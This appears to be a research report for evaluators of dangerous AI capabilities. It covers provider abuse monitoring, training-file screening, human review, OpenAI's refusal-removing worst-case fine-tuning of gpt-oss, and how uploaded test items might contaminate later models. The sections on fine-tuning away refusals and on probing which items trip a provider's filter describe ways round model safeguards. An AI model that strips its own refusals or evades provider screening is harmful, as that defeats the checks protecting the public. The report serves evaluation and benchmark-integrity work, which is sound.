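Microsoft similarly separates abuse monitoring from feature storage. By default, its system checks prompts and replies for signs of abuse. If it finds any, it may select a sample for automated review, followed by human review if necessary. Customers whose accounts Microsoft manages directly can apply for modified abuse monitoring, under which Microsoft doesn't store prompts and replies for that purpose or have people review them.

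Automated checks may still run as each prompt arrives. If they detect what looks like severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again. Running a test for dangerous abilities could trigger this, so it would be wise for the evaluator to explain the work to Microsoft beforehand.

An approved customer can look up the "ContentLogging" setting in the Azure web portal or with a command-line tool. The setting appears, with the value "false", only when storage of prompts and replies is off, so an evaluator that can't find it should assume that Microsoft may store them.

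The "ContentLogging" value doesn't apply to the training file, because modified abuse monitoring doesn't cover uploaded data. Microsoft stores that file in the customer's own cloud resource. The customer can add its own encryption key to Microsoft's, though some preview features don't support this. In the example, an evaluator whose "ContentLogging" value was "false" would have kept its 200 test questions out of the monitoring store, but its 200 elicitation items and their answers would have remained in file storage.

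When Microsoft tests a fine-tuned model for harmful behaviour before release, it logs only whether the customer may deploy the model. If an evaluator's model failed, the log would show the failure but not the harmful answers that caused it.

An evaluator that fine-tunes a model on Amazon's or Google's cloud should ask that company whether its retention settings cover training files and tuned weights, or only prompts and replies.

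## Who at the provider can read the data, and what happens to hazardous material?

Software checks an evaluator's data at several points in a fine-tuning job, and the provider's employees may read some of what it flags. OpenAI and Microsoft describe human review of prompts and replies, but not of training files. Thinking Machines Lab reserves the right to review both.

Providers make these checks because fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards trained into a model. The research institute Stanford HAI reported this effect in OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo. A test of dangerous abilities looks like misuse, so providers are most likely to block, keep or read the items that the evaluator most wants to protect.

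### Screening the training file

Microsoft checks training files for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. It doesn't charge customers whose files fail, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a guide to tuning models of the GPT-4 generation. The sample error message lists the harmful categories but not the offending lines.

None of the four categories specifically covers biology or weapons. A neutrally worded laboratory protocol for growing a dangerous virus might pass, while a less hazardous item that mentions a massacre might fail for violence. An evaluator therefore can't tell in advance which items will fail, and the most hazardous ones may pass.

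OpenAI describes file screening in its guide to reinforcement fine-tuning but not in its guide to supervised fine-tuning. Customers have still encountered it. In OpenAI community forum threads from August and October 2025, they described training files that OpenAI rejected as unsafe, including one that had passed its public moderation tool. An evaluator can still use that tool for a rough check, since OpenAI lists it as keeping neither logs nor application state, but a file that passes may still be rejected.

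### Testing the tuned model

After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, each with its own pass threshold. The list doesn't include biology, weapons or hacking by name, but the "illicit" and "advice" categories are broad enough to cover all three. If OpenAI blocks a model, it tells the customer which categories the model failed.

Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model and measures how often it produces harmful content of the same four kinds. The test runs in a private workspace in the customer's geography. For this test, Microsoft stores only the verdict, not the training data. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have set up their own content filters.

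An evaluator that wants to know what a model can do without refusals has to train it to answer questions it would normally decline. The better this training works, the more likely the model is to fail these tests. OpenAI suggests using the failed categories to decide what to retrain, but for this evaluator that would undo the elicitation.

The tests can also be inconsistent. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer training on plans for data analysis reported that a model had failed OpenAI's tests. The customer then retrained with the same settings on an older dataset that had previously passed, and that model failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent the problem and that new jobs should work.

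### Who can read flagged content

Microsoft gives the most detailed account of human review. Its reviewers can see prompts and replies only if the monitoring system has flagged them or they are part of a potentially abusive pattern. The reviewers are authorized employees who work on specially secured computers and look up individual requests by number. They need a team manager's approval each time they want temporary access. Reviewers for models deployed in the European Economic Area are also located there.

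Under these limits, a reviewer could still read much of a dangerous-capability test. Two hundred questions on one hazardous subject might look like an abusive pattern, and then even the milder questions would be open to review. Microsoft's account of human review covers prompts and replies, but neither permits nor rules out review of training files.

OpenAI is less specific. It explicitly allows human review under Safety Retention, and its ban on such review under Private Retention implies that staff may read ordinary abuse-monitoring logs. Those logs could include parts of an elicitation set. OpenAI doesn't explain in its data-controls guide whether staff may open the stored file.

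Thinking Machines Lab may monitor all customer content, including uploaded datasets, "through automated or manual review" to check compliance with its terms and the law, or for other safety purposes, but it doesn't have to. Its terms limit access to confidential material to employees and contractors who need it, but they don't limit manual review to flagged items. The terms would therefore allow an employee to read all 200 elicitation items even if no filter flagged them.

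### A biology set that the provider flags

Suppose the evaluator's 600 items test whether a model can give expert help with dangerous pathogens, and the provider's screening flags 50 of the 200 elicitation items. The job fails, but the provider still has the file. If the provider reports only the categories of harm that it detected, the evaluator has to guess which 50 items to remove. The evaluator could find them by uploading the file in small pieces, but a series of rejected biology files would look like an attempt to get around the filter.

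If the evaluator removes the 50 items, it trains the model on the 150 that are mildest by the filter's criteria. The model then gets less training on the most dangerous part of the subject, so the test may understate what the model can do.

The job might instead pass the screening and produce a model that readily answers hazardous questions. That model could fail the provider's safety tests. If it passes them, the evaluator sends it the 200 test questions, and the monitoring system might flag 120. Reviewers could then read those questions and the model's replies, unless the evaluator has a setting that prevents it.

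The provider could also suspend the account. Thinking Machines Lab may do so immediately if it reasonably decides that a customer's use poses a security risk to a third party or breaks its rules. It will make reasonable efforts to notify the customer, but it accepts no liability for lost data. The customer must still pay any charges that arise during the suspension. If the company ends the contract because of a breach, the customer loses the usual 30 days to export its data. The evaluator could lose any checkpoints it had not yet downloaded.

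Each of these steps is allowed by at least one provider's terms. The forum posts confirm only that files were rejected and models were blocked, and none of the posts is from someone identified as an evaluator of dangerous abilities.

### What the evaluator owes to others

An evaluator may not be free to upload its own test, because subject experts often write the hardest items and may want their involvement kept private. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of biology prompts that tests whether models refuse hazardous requests, thanks its expert writers only as an anonymous group. Before uploading such a set, an evaluator would have to remove names from comments, file names and metadata. Even then, a specialist might recognize an unusual laboratory method as the work of a particular group.

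The experts may also have agreed to let their items be used for testing but not for training. Thinking Machines Lab requires customers to have all the rights and permissions they need for their datasets, and to cover the company's costs if someone brings a claim over the data. The terms cap most of the company's liability at the greater of \$100 or the past year's fees, but not the customer's duty to cover these costs. The safest approach is to get the experts' written consent to fine-tuning when they write the items.

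Organizations that handle dangerous knowledge often have an information-hazard policy, a set of rules about who may see material that could help someone cause harm. Uploading a file weakens the evaluator's control over who sees it, because the provider chooses which employees review it. The evaluator could ask the provider to name the reviewers and have them sign a non-disclosure agreement. The evaluator could also redact dangerous details, but in an elicitation set those details may be what the model needs to learn.

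Export-control laws restrict sending some technical information to other countries. Under US law, showing controlled information to a foreign national inside the country can also count as an export. Thinking Machines Lab makes customers responsible for following the laws that apply to its service, so an evaluator with controlled material needs to know where the provider's servers are and who might read it.

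Thinking Machines Lab also prohibits customers from uploading data whose distribution the law restricts. That would exclude classified material, which in any case belongs only on systems the government has approved for it. A government institute with a classified test would need a model that runs on such a system.

Another clause bans using the service for "benchmarking or competitive analysis of the Service". This probably doesn't prevent an evaluator from testing an open-weight model that the company only hosts, but it could cover tests of the company's own models. A negotiated enterprise agreement overrides the standard terms where the two conflict. An evaluator could use one to get permission for the test, agree in advance on how the company will handle flagged items, and limit manual review.

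### OpenAI's worst-case tuning of gpt-oss

A developer can avoid most of these obstacles by doing the elicitation itself. OpenAI did so before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker with good data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing could make the model.

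They used reinforcement learning on OpenAI's own training systems to remove almost all the model's refusals, and then to improve its abilities in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to browse the web and gave it public benchmarks, internal datasets and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. They held back the professional-level challenges for the final test.

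| Test | Result for the tuned model |
|---|---|
| Four biology benchmarks run by OpenAI | One point above OpenAI's o3 model on unwritten laboratory knowledge; below o3 on the other three |
| Four biology tests from the non-profit SecureBio | About level with o3 on average; roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, a rival open-weight model, with browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | Slightly better than before tuning, but within the margin of error; below o3 |
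| Five simulated computer networks | No successes without hints, as for every model in the comparison |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. In hacking, the original model never refused and browsing rarely helped, so further training made little difference. If this holds for other models, an outside evaluator could get much of the benefit of fine-tuning from a version of the model that doesn't refuse, without uploading its experts' worked answers.

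That conclusion is tentative because OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement training, which left less room for improvement. Wallace and colleagues also warn that their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple, so they may not have brought out the model's full ability.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either area. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI released gpt-oss but kept the tuned versions private.

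This arrangement kept the tuning data inside OpenAI, but the company was then judging its own product just before release. METR gave outside feedback, and SecureBio ran its tests jointly with OpenAI, though Wallace and colleagues do not say how many of the questions OpenAI's staff could read. Because the weights of gpt-oss are public, an outside evaluator can now repeat the exercise on its own machines.

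### What outside evaluators have received

There is little public evidence of outside evaluators getting similar access to closed models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 precedent for fine-tuning on custom data but names no government institute or other outside body that received such access in 2025. The paper relies on public information, so it may omit confidential agreements.

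In the nearest recent case they describe, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to several versions of the filters that screen a model's prompts and replies. The companies also shared details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. This helped the two agencies look for ways around the filters, but it didn't let them fine-tune the underlying model on their own examples.

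Models without refusals may become easier for outside evaluators to get. Charnock and colleagues read the European code of practice as requiring companies that sign it to give evaluators the versions with the fewest safety measures, at least for monitoring after release. They argue that these versions should probably be available for full risk assessments too. They also consider fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data to be "clearly within reach" for the leading companies.

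Evaluators would also need more time. The AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while under the code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A rejected training file or a blocked model could use up much of such a short test period.

### Should developers see hazardous test items?

The main argument for showing developers the items is that they can then fix what went wrong. If an evaluator reports only that a model gave dangerous help on 70 of 200 questions, the developer doesn't know which safeguards failed. With the questions and replies, it could adjust its filters, and its biologists could check whether the answers counted as dangerous would work in a laboratory.

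A developer that can run the test itself can repeat it on every new version of its model without waiting for an outsider. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta reports that it ran three of the biology tests that SecureBio and OpenAI had used on gpt-oss and found that its model did no better than comparable open models. Such comparisons are possible when several companies use the same tests.

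However, a developer that has seen the questions could train the model to refuse those 200 questions and close variations while leaving most of the dangerous ability intact. The model would then appear safe on the next test, but it might still help someone who phrased a request differently.

A developer that holds a test can easily turn it into training data. Meta tested its model on WMDP, a public set of questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. OpenAI had trained an unreleased version of gpt-oss on questions from the same set to make it more capable. It did this openly, so it isn't evidence of cheating, but a developer that wanted to improve its scores could do the same with a private test. The *BioTIER* team faced a related conflict of interest because it took money from several AI firms, so it gave them no role in writing the prompts.

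The danger of a leak is a weaker reason to withhold the items from a large developer, which may already hold similar material. OpenAI, for example, has questions with detailed marking instructions covering five stages of creating a biological threat. Using a cloud company or a small company that hosts open-weight models keeps the test from the developer, but these providers may have less experience handling dangerous answers.

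The evaluator can avoid some of this conflict by scoring the model before showing the developer anything. Suppose it tunes the model through a separate cloud company and finds 70 dangerous replies to its 200 test questions. It could publish the score, give the developer 20 of those replies with the questions that produced them, and stop using those questions in later tests. The developer would have concrete failures to work on, and the evaluator would still have 180 questions the developer had not seen. But 20 examples might miss some of the ways the safeguards fail, and if the failures were severe, the evaluator might have to give up more questions so the developer could fix them quickly.

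## How could uploaded test items reach later models?

Uploaded items could enter a later model's training data by several routes, either copied directly or used as a pattern for new examples. A limited search of incident reports found no documented case of this happening to a fine-tuning file. The standard terms forbid all but a few of these routes, but some routes require only a wrong setting or an ordinary mistake.

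### The routes

| Route | What has to go wrong | Do the standard terms forbid it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-sharing setting | An account owner turns it on or forgets that it is on | No | The setting exists; no known case involving a private test |
| Accidental inclusion | A script or employee copies customer files into a training set | Yes | No known case; other customer data has gone astray |
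| Similar items written by people | Staff read the items and commission more like them | Close copies, yes; general lessons, unclear | No known case |
| Synthetic data | Someone uses the items as a pattern for generated ones | Yes, at least at Thinking Machines Lab | A common technique; no known case with uploads |
| Reuse of the tuned model's replies | The provider trains on its logs, or the evaluator publishes the replies | The provider's reuse, yes; use of published copies, no | No known case |
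| Breach or insider | Someone steals or misdirects the file, and a copy spreads | Yes, but the terms don't bind outsiders who find a copy | Leaks of other data |
| Deliberate training | A developer decides to break its promise | Yes | No known case with private uploads |

OpenAI has a setting for sharing feedback, separate from its settings for sharing whole categories of data. If an account owner enables it, any member of the organization who marks a reply "thumbs down" on OpenAI's model-testing page can send OpenAI the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files, and OpenAI may train on it. A colleague who only wanted to report a bad answer could release test items this way. Accounts with zero data retention can't turn on any of these settings, so an elicitation set in such an account is protected from this route.

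Uploaded test items would reach later models by accident only if a data-gathering script read storage that it should skip, and the provider might not notice. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) point out in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* that test items in user data are often wrapped in instructions, shortened or reworded, which makes them hard to filter out even when the benchmark is well known. If the benchmark is private, the provider also has no public copy to compare against.

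Companies do mishandle customer data. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic confirms it suffered a data leak*, a contractor sent a file of customer information to the wrong outside party, which Anthropic called an isolated human error. The file did not enter a training set, though.

A reviewer who reads flagged questions could ask contractors to write 500 more like them. If the contractors worked from the customer's text, this would break the limits that OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab place on how they use customer data. But the reviewer might remember only that the model was bad at working out why a cell culture had failed, and the company might then buy training data on that subject. Neither company's terms clearly rule this out. This training could also make the model better at the task, so a higher score on the next test would partly reflect real improvement.

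*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination into five types by the safeguard each one bypasses, and keeping a test set private stops only direct exposure of the items. A model can still score higher after training on the documents behind the questions or on many problems with the same pattern.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a developer can benefit from evaluation data without training on it, by using a small sample to generate similar examples or to decide how much of each kind of data to include in training. Two hundred items with answers would be enough to start from. Filters that look for matching strings of words would miss rephrased versions of the items.

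Thinking Machines Lab's ban on using datasets to improve its technology covers synthetic data, and OpenAI's list of permitted uses probably excludes it too. But OpenAI's list includes preventing abuse, so OpenAI could argue that it may use flagged questions to improve its misuse filters. A later model with such a filter might block the evaluator's questions more reliably than equally dangerous questions that weren't used to improve the filter.

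Once test items reach the public web, any developer's crawler can collect them, even if that developer has no contract with the evaluator. Items could become public through a breach, or because the evaluator published the tuned model's replies as examples. Ordinary product features can also expose private text. OECD's *Claude AI Shared Chats Expose Sensitive Data via Google Search* (2026) describes how conversations that people had shared through a feature of Anthropic's chatbot became searchable on Google, though these were consumer chats rather than API data.

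### Why an outsider would rarely see a case

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has occurred. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their training data, and evaluators have no right to search it. Angulo and colleagues note that questioning a closed model can't establish that a test was absent from its training. According to Balloccu and colleagues, some models also have filters that stop them from repeating their training text. A model can also benefit from an item without being able to reproduce it.

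Even the provider may not know that it has trained a model on a customer's test items. If a script collected one customer's file of 200 items among millions of documents, nobody would have a particular reason to look for it. A case would most likely become public through a whistleblower, a lawsuit or the provider's own announcement. The closest documented cases therefore involve developers that got test material in other ways.

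### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems that the research organization Epoch AI built and kept almost entirely unpublished. According to the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the mathematicians who wrote the problems signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email. Many didn't know that OpenAI was paying for the work and could see most of it.

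According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the problems and their solutions, except for a 50-problem holdout set, for which it was to receive only the problems. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the benchmark, but it can't share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and got it before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024.

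Replying to the post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologized for the secrecy and said the two organizations had "a verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training". Some readers urged him to get it in writing. A contributing mathematician doubted that this would help much, because outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI kept to it and people often train on data without noticing. Another reader answered that a written promise would at least increase OpenAI's legal risk if a whistleblower came forward.

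Besiroglu wrote as if the holdout set already existed, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said his team was still developing it. Until it was ready, Epoch AI couldn't vouch for OpenAI's claim that o3 had solved 25 percent of the problems. OpenAI had run that test itself, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* confirms that Epoch AI took no part. Glazer personally believed the score and thought OpenAI had not trained on the benchmark.

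Several readers worried that OpenAI could test many small experimental models on the problems and keep whichever changes raised the score. A promise not to train on the problems wouldn't cover this use, which would shape later models without adding any problem to the training data. An evaluator negotiating a contract should therefore ask the provider to rule out internal testing as well as training.

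Epoch AI later compared results on problems for which OpenAI had the solutions with results on problems for which OpenAI did not have them. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

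If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its models should have done better on the problems in the middle column. In Tier 4 they did worse, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports "no evidence of over-fitting" for GPT-5.2 Pro. In Tiers 1–3 GPT-5.4 Pro did ten points better, as we would expect if the solutions had leaked. But that gap is only about five of the 53 held-out problems, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* says neither of that model's differences is statistically significant. OpenAI also had the text of every problem in Tiers 1–3, so that comparison couldn't reveal training on answers OpenAI had worked out itself.

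Epoch AI ran the GPT-5.2 Pro test by hand on the ChatGPT website because of technical trouble with the API. This sent the held-out Tier 4 problems through the systems of OpenAI, the company Epoch AI was withholding them from. OpenAI didn't get the solutions this way, but even a careful evaluator may have to expose its questions to get a result.

FrontierMath shows that a developer can have most of a supposedly private test without the knowledge of the people who wrote it, but not that OpenAI trained on the problems. OpenAI had also paid for and owned the problems, whereas a fine-tuning customer keeps ownership of its file and has written limits on what the provider may do with it.

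### Chatbot Arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank models publicly. A developer that hosts its own model receives every prompt the site sends to that model, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data.

To find out how much such data helps, they fine-tuned three versions of a seven-billion-parameter language model that differed only in whether none, 30 percent or 70 percent of their training data came from the arena. Each version then answered 500 difficult prompts from ArenaHard, a fixed test drawn from arena prompts, and GPT-4o judged its answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

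| Share of arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The arena data therefore made the model better at arena-style prompts without improving its general knowledge. Some of the gain may have come from repeated questions. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3 percent reappeared word for word in January 2025.

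LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the experiment used a fixed test with a machine judge, so it didn't show how much a model would gain in the live ranking. Singh and colleagues had chosen the test, ArenaHard, because its results correlate very closely with the live rankings. But that correlation is across different models, and a model trained on arena data might improve more on ArenaHard than with human voters. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer that competes in the arena.

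A fine-tuning upload would normally be much smaller than the arena data in this experiment. The version with 30 percent arena data was trained on about 50,000 arena examples, counting any repeats, compared with 200 in the elicitation set. Developers also receive arena data as a normal part of the service, so using it breaks no promise to a customer. The experiment shows what training on such data can do but doesn't show that any company did it, although Singh and colleagues think developers probably use the data to gain an advantage.

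There is some evidence that model developers train on evaluation data. Bansal and Maini (2025) write in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that Google fine-tuned its Gemma models on arena conversations to raise their ranking. The arena's operators had published part of that data, so this was not a leak of a private test.

### Benchmarks pasted into ChatGPT

Balloccu and colleagues reviewed research that tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between late November 2022 and early October 2023. They found 255 papers and judged 212 relevant. In 90 of those, the researchers had used the ChatGPT website, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on what people typed. They sent about 4.7 million samples in total, from 263 datasets. The reviewers saw no sign that any had opted out, and some had included the correct answers in their prompts.

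The total is an estimate, because the reviewers generally assumed that a paper had used a whole dataset when it didn't report how much. They inferred from OpenAI's policy that it could have trained on the samples, but couldn't check whether it did. They cite another group's finding that after OpenAI updated ChatGPT, it improved on benchmarks it had already been exposed to. That fits with contamination, but the update could also have improved the model in general.

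Most of the exposure came before OpenAI released the ChatGPT API in March 2023, and the reviewers didn't count data sent through the API because OpenAI's policy excluded it from training. The same kind of exclusion covers fine-tuning files, so the review applies more closely to an employee who pastes test items into a personal chatbot account to check their wording. Doing this can still expose the items. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* reports that six leading American companies train their models on users' conversations, and only some of them let people opt out.

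### What developers and evaluators stand to gain

A few extra percentage points on a popular benchmark could bring a developer tens of millions of dollars, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024). Developers already try to improve their rankings by permitted means. Singh and colleagues counted 27 unreleased variants that Meta tested in the arena before it launched Llama 4. Willison argued that letting companies test many variants and publish only the best score encourages them to game the system.

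Secretly training on a customer's file would be much riskier. OpenAI's cap on damages doesn't cover wilful misconduct, and if the training became known, other business customers might stop trusting the company with their data. Several employees would probably have to take part and keep quiet. One participant in the FrontierMath discussion put the odds at two to one or better against a company taking questions from its API logs, citing bad publicity, internal privacy rules and the risk of whistleblowers. He had since become less confident. Developers would also lose a way to measure real progress.

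These considerations make a developer unlikely to train deliberately on a little-known private test, since a better score on it would bring little publicity. They do less to prevent accidental training, because a developer has no commercial reason to search its training data for one customer's items, and finding them would mean admitting a breach of contract. The company risks even less if a reviewer passes on general lessons from the items, since this may break no rule and leave no copied text.

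Evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. Epoch AI depended on OpenAI's funding to build FrontierMath, and some companies that rank models also sell training data to the developers they rank. Bansal and Maini cite Scale AI as an example, whose customers include OpenAI and Cohere. If the same experts write a company's private test and its training data, similar questions could reach a model even if no provider misuses an upload.

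Bansal and Maini also simulated a milder problem, in which no test questions leak but the same people write the training answers and judge the results. They used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as stand-ins for two companies' experts and trained one copy of a Mistral model on each one's answers. When the two judges compared the copies on 805 prompts, GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers 51 percent of the time, while Claude preferred that copy 39 percent of the time. Human experts might behave differently, but the result suggests that a test can favour a client's model even if the questions stay secret. Bansal and Maini recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties to developers and that different people write the training data and run the tests.

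## How much would a leak change scores, and could the evaluator detect it?

If a later model's true accuracy is 30 percent, a leak of the 200 uploaded items could raise its score on the full 600-item test by anywhere from almost nothing to about 23 percentage points, depending on how well it memorized the answers. The evaluator could detect a large effect by comparing the uploaded items with the ones it withheld, but it would probably miss a small one. A leak can also improve the model's answers to the withheld items, in which case the comparison may show no gap even though the score has risen a lot.

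### A formula for the inflated score

Let $a$ be the model's true accuracy and $c$ the share of the test that leaked. Let $r$ be the share of leaked items that the model would otherwise have failed but now answers from memory. Then:

$$\text{observed score} = a + c(1-a)r$$

Suppose a developer trains a later model on the 200 items that the evaluator uploaded with answers, and the evaluator then tests that model on all 600 items. With $a = 0.30$, $c = 1/3$ and $r = 0.6$, the leak raises the observed score from 0.30 to 0.44, because the model correctly answers 84 of the 140 leaked items it would otherwise have failed.

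| Group of 200 items | No leak | Leak with $r = 0.6$ | Leak with $r = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded with answers | 30% | 72% | 37% |
| Sent as prompts only | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Withheld | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Whole test | 30% | 44% | 32.3% |

The formula assumes that the leaked items are as hard as the rest, and that training on them doesn't make the model fail items it would otherwise have got right. It also assumes that this training doesn't improve the model's general skill, so its accuracy on the other 400 items stays at 30 percent, but this is sometimes far from true.

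### How many copies does it take?

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how scores rise as a test appears more often in a model's training data. They trained small language models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. Some models were trained with no copies. The total amount of text was the same for all models of a given size, so extra copies replaced web text.

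With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as well as clean ones. At around 100 copies their scores jumped to the ceiling, so $r$ in the formula went from roughly 0 to nearly 1. Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, the contaminated models solved almost none, no better than clean ones, because they had memorized solutions without learning to do the math.

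A hundred copies is a large amount, about 140 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), or 2 percent of the largest model's training text. The evaluator's 200 items, at the same average length, would come to about 56,000 tokens. Some versions of Meta's Llama 4 were trained on 30 trillion tokens, so one stray copy of the items would be about two billionths of the total. If $r$ depends on the share of the training text, a single accidental copy in a large model's initial training would probably have very little effect. The same file could matter much more in a later fine-tuning set, because that set is far smaller and the model may train on it several times.

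Training after the leak also changes its effect. Schaeffer and colleagues found that training for up to 16 times as long on fresh text diluted the contamination, more easily in larger models. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems improved predictions of the test solutions in models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test, but worsened them in models trained on more than ten, apparently because those models lost what they had memorized.

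The effect of a leak also depends on the temperature the evaluator uses, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Scores fell most on problems with long solutions, because the model has more chances to stray from the memorized text. Raising the temperature probably protects a multiple-choice test less, since the model only has to remember a letter.

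These models were tiny by current standards and could barely do math without help, so the experiment can't show how memorization combines with real skill in a large model. The number of copies needed could also be quite different in a large model.

### Gains that spread to other items

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, ran a comparison close to the evaluator's. They randomly split each of several benchmarks in half, fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on one half, and tested it on both. In some runs they used exact copies of the questions, and in others rewritten versions that required the same reasoning. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the worked answers.

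| Benchmark and training items | Accuracy before | Half used for training | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories), exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MuSR, rewritten versions | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| MBPP (short Python problems), exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MBPP, rewritten versions | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

The results for exact copies of MBPP roughly fit the formula's assumptions. The model gained 16.6 points on the half it had seen, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.31, and only 2.4 points on the other half. On MuSR, scores on both halves rose by about 20 points. An evaluator that compared the two halves would have found a gap of less than one point and might have concluded that nothing had leaked.

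Training on the rewritten MBPP items raised accuracy by seven to nine points on both halves and left a gap of only 1.5 points between them, so comparing the halves could miss a leak of paraphrased items. The evaluator could see the same result if a provider modeled synthetic training data on uploaded items.

The effect also appeared with less contamination. The researchers estimated that about four in every 10,000 examples in Olmo 3's public training data were near-equivalents of any given MBPP problem. They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples each, including four rewritten versions of every problem in one half of MuSR. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models fine-tuned on clean data, although in Olmo 3's case this was partly because the clean model had got worse.

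A model that does better on unseen questions has arguably improved. On MuSR the improvement seems to have been narrow, since accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles stayed flat. But Olmo 3 was close to guessing on those puzzles, so they were a poor check. On MBPP the rewritten items also raised the score on a second programming test, HumanEval, from 55 to 67 percent, which looks more like real skill. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a related control test on which the model scores well above chance. A rise on the main test alone would suggest a narrow gain.

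A withheld set still removes the inflation that comes from memorized answers. Anthropic disclosed in a correction to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained the model on both the public training puzzles and the public test puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. It replaced a chart of scores on the public test with scores on the semi-private set, which it had not trained on. The new scores may include some benefit from practice on the same type of puzzle.

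### Comparing uploaded items with withheld ones

To look for memorization, the evaluator subtracts the later model's accuracy on the withheld items from its accuracy on the uploaded items. Luck alone will produce some difference. For two groups of 200 at 30 percent accuracy, the standard error of the difference (its typical size when nothing has leaked) is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.30 \times 0.70}{200}} \approx 0.046$$

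That is 4.6 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 9 points only 5 percent of the time, so a smaller gap isn't significant by the usual convention.

In the example with $r = 0.6$, the gap is 42 points, or about nine standard errors, which is easy to detect. With $r = 0.1$, the expected gap is 7 points, and the evaluator would miss it about two times in three. The evaluator would need around 700 items in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that small. If the formula's assumptions hold, though, a leak that small is fairly harmless, since it adds only 2.3 points to the score on the whole test.

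To run this comparison on a closed model, the evaluator must send the withheld questions to the provider, so they are no longer withheld. The evaluator could send only 100 of them and keep the other 100 for later, but the standard error would rise to 5.6 points and the gap would have to exceed 11 points to be detectable.

If the evaluator finds a significant gap, it can discard the uploaded items and report the score on the withheld ones. That score, about 30 percent, is not inflated by the leak, but it is less precise. Its margin of error is about 6 points with 200 items, compared with 4 points for a clean test of 600.

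### Why chance must decide which items to upload

Randomly assigning items to be uploaded or held back prevents systematic differences between the two groups. If an evaluator instead uploaded its easier or older items and held back its best ones, a later model could do better on the uploaded group without having trained on it.

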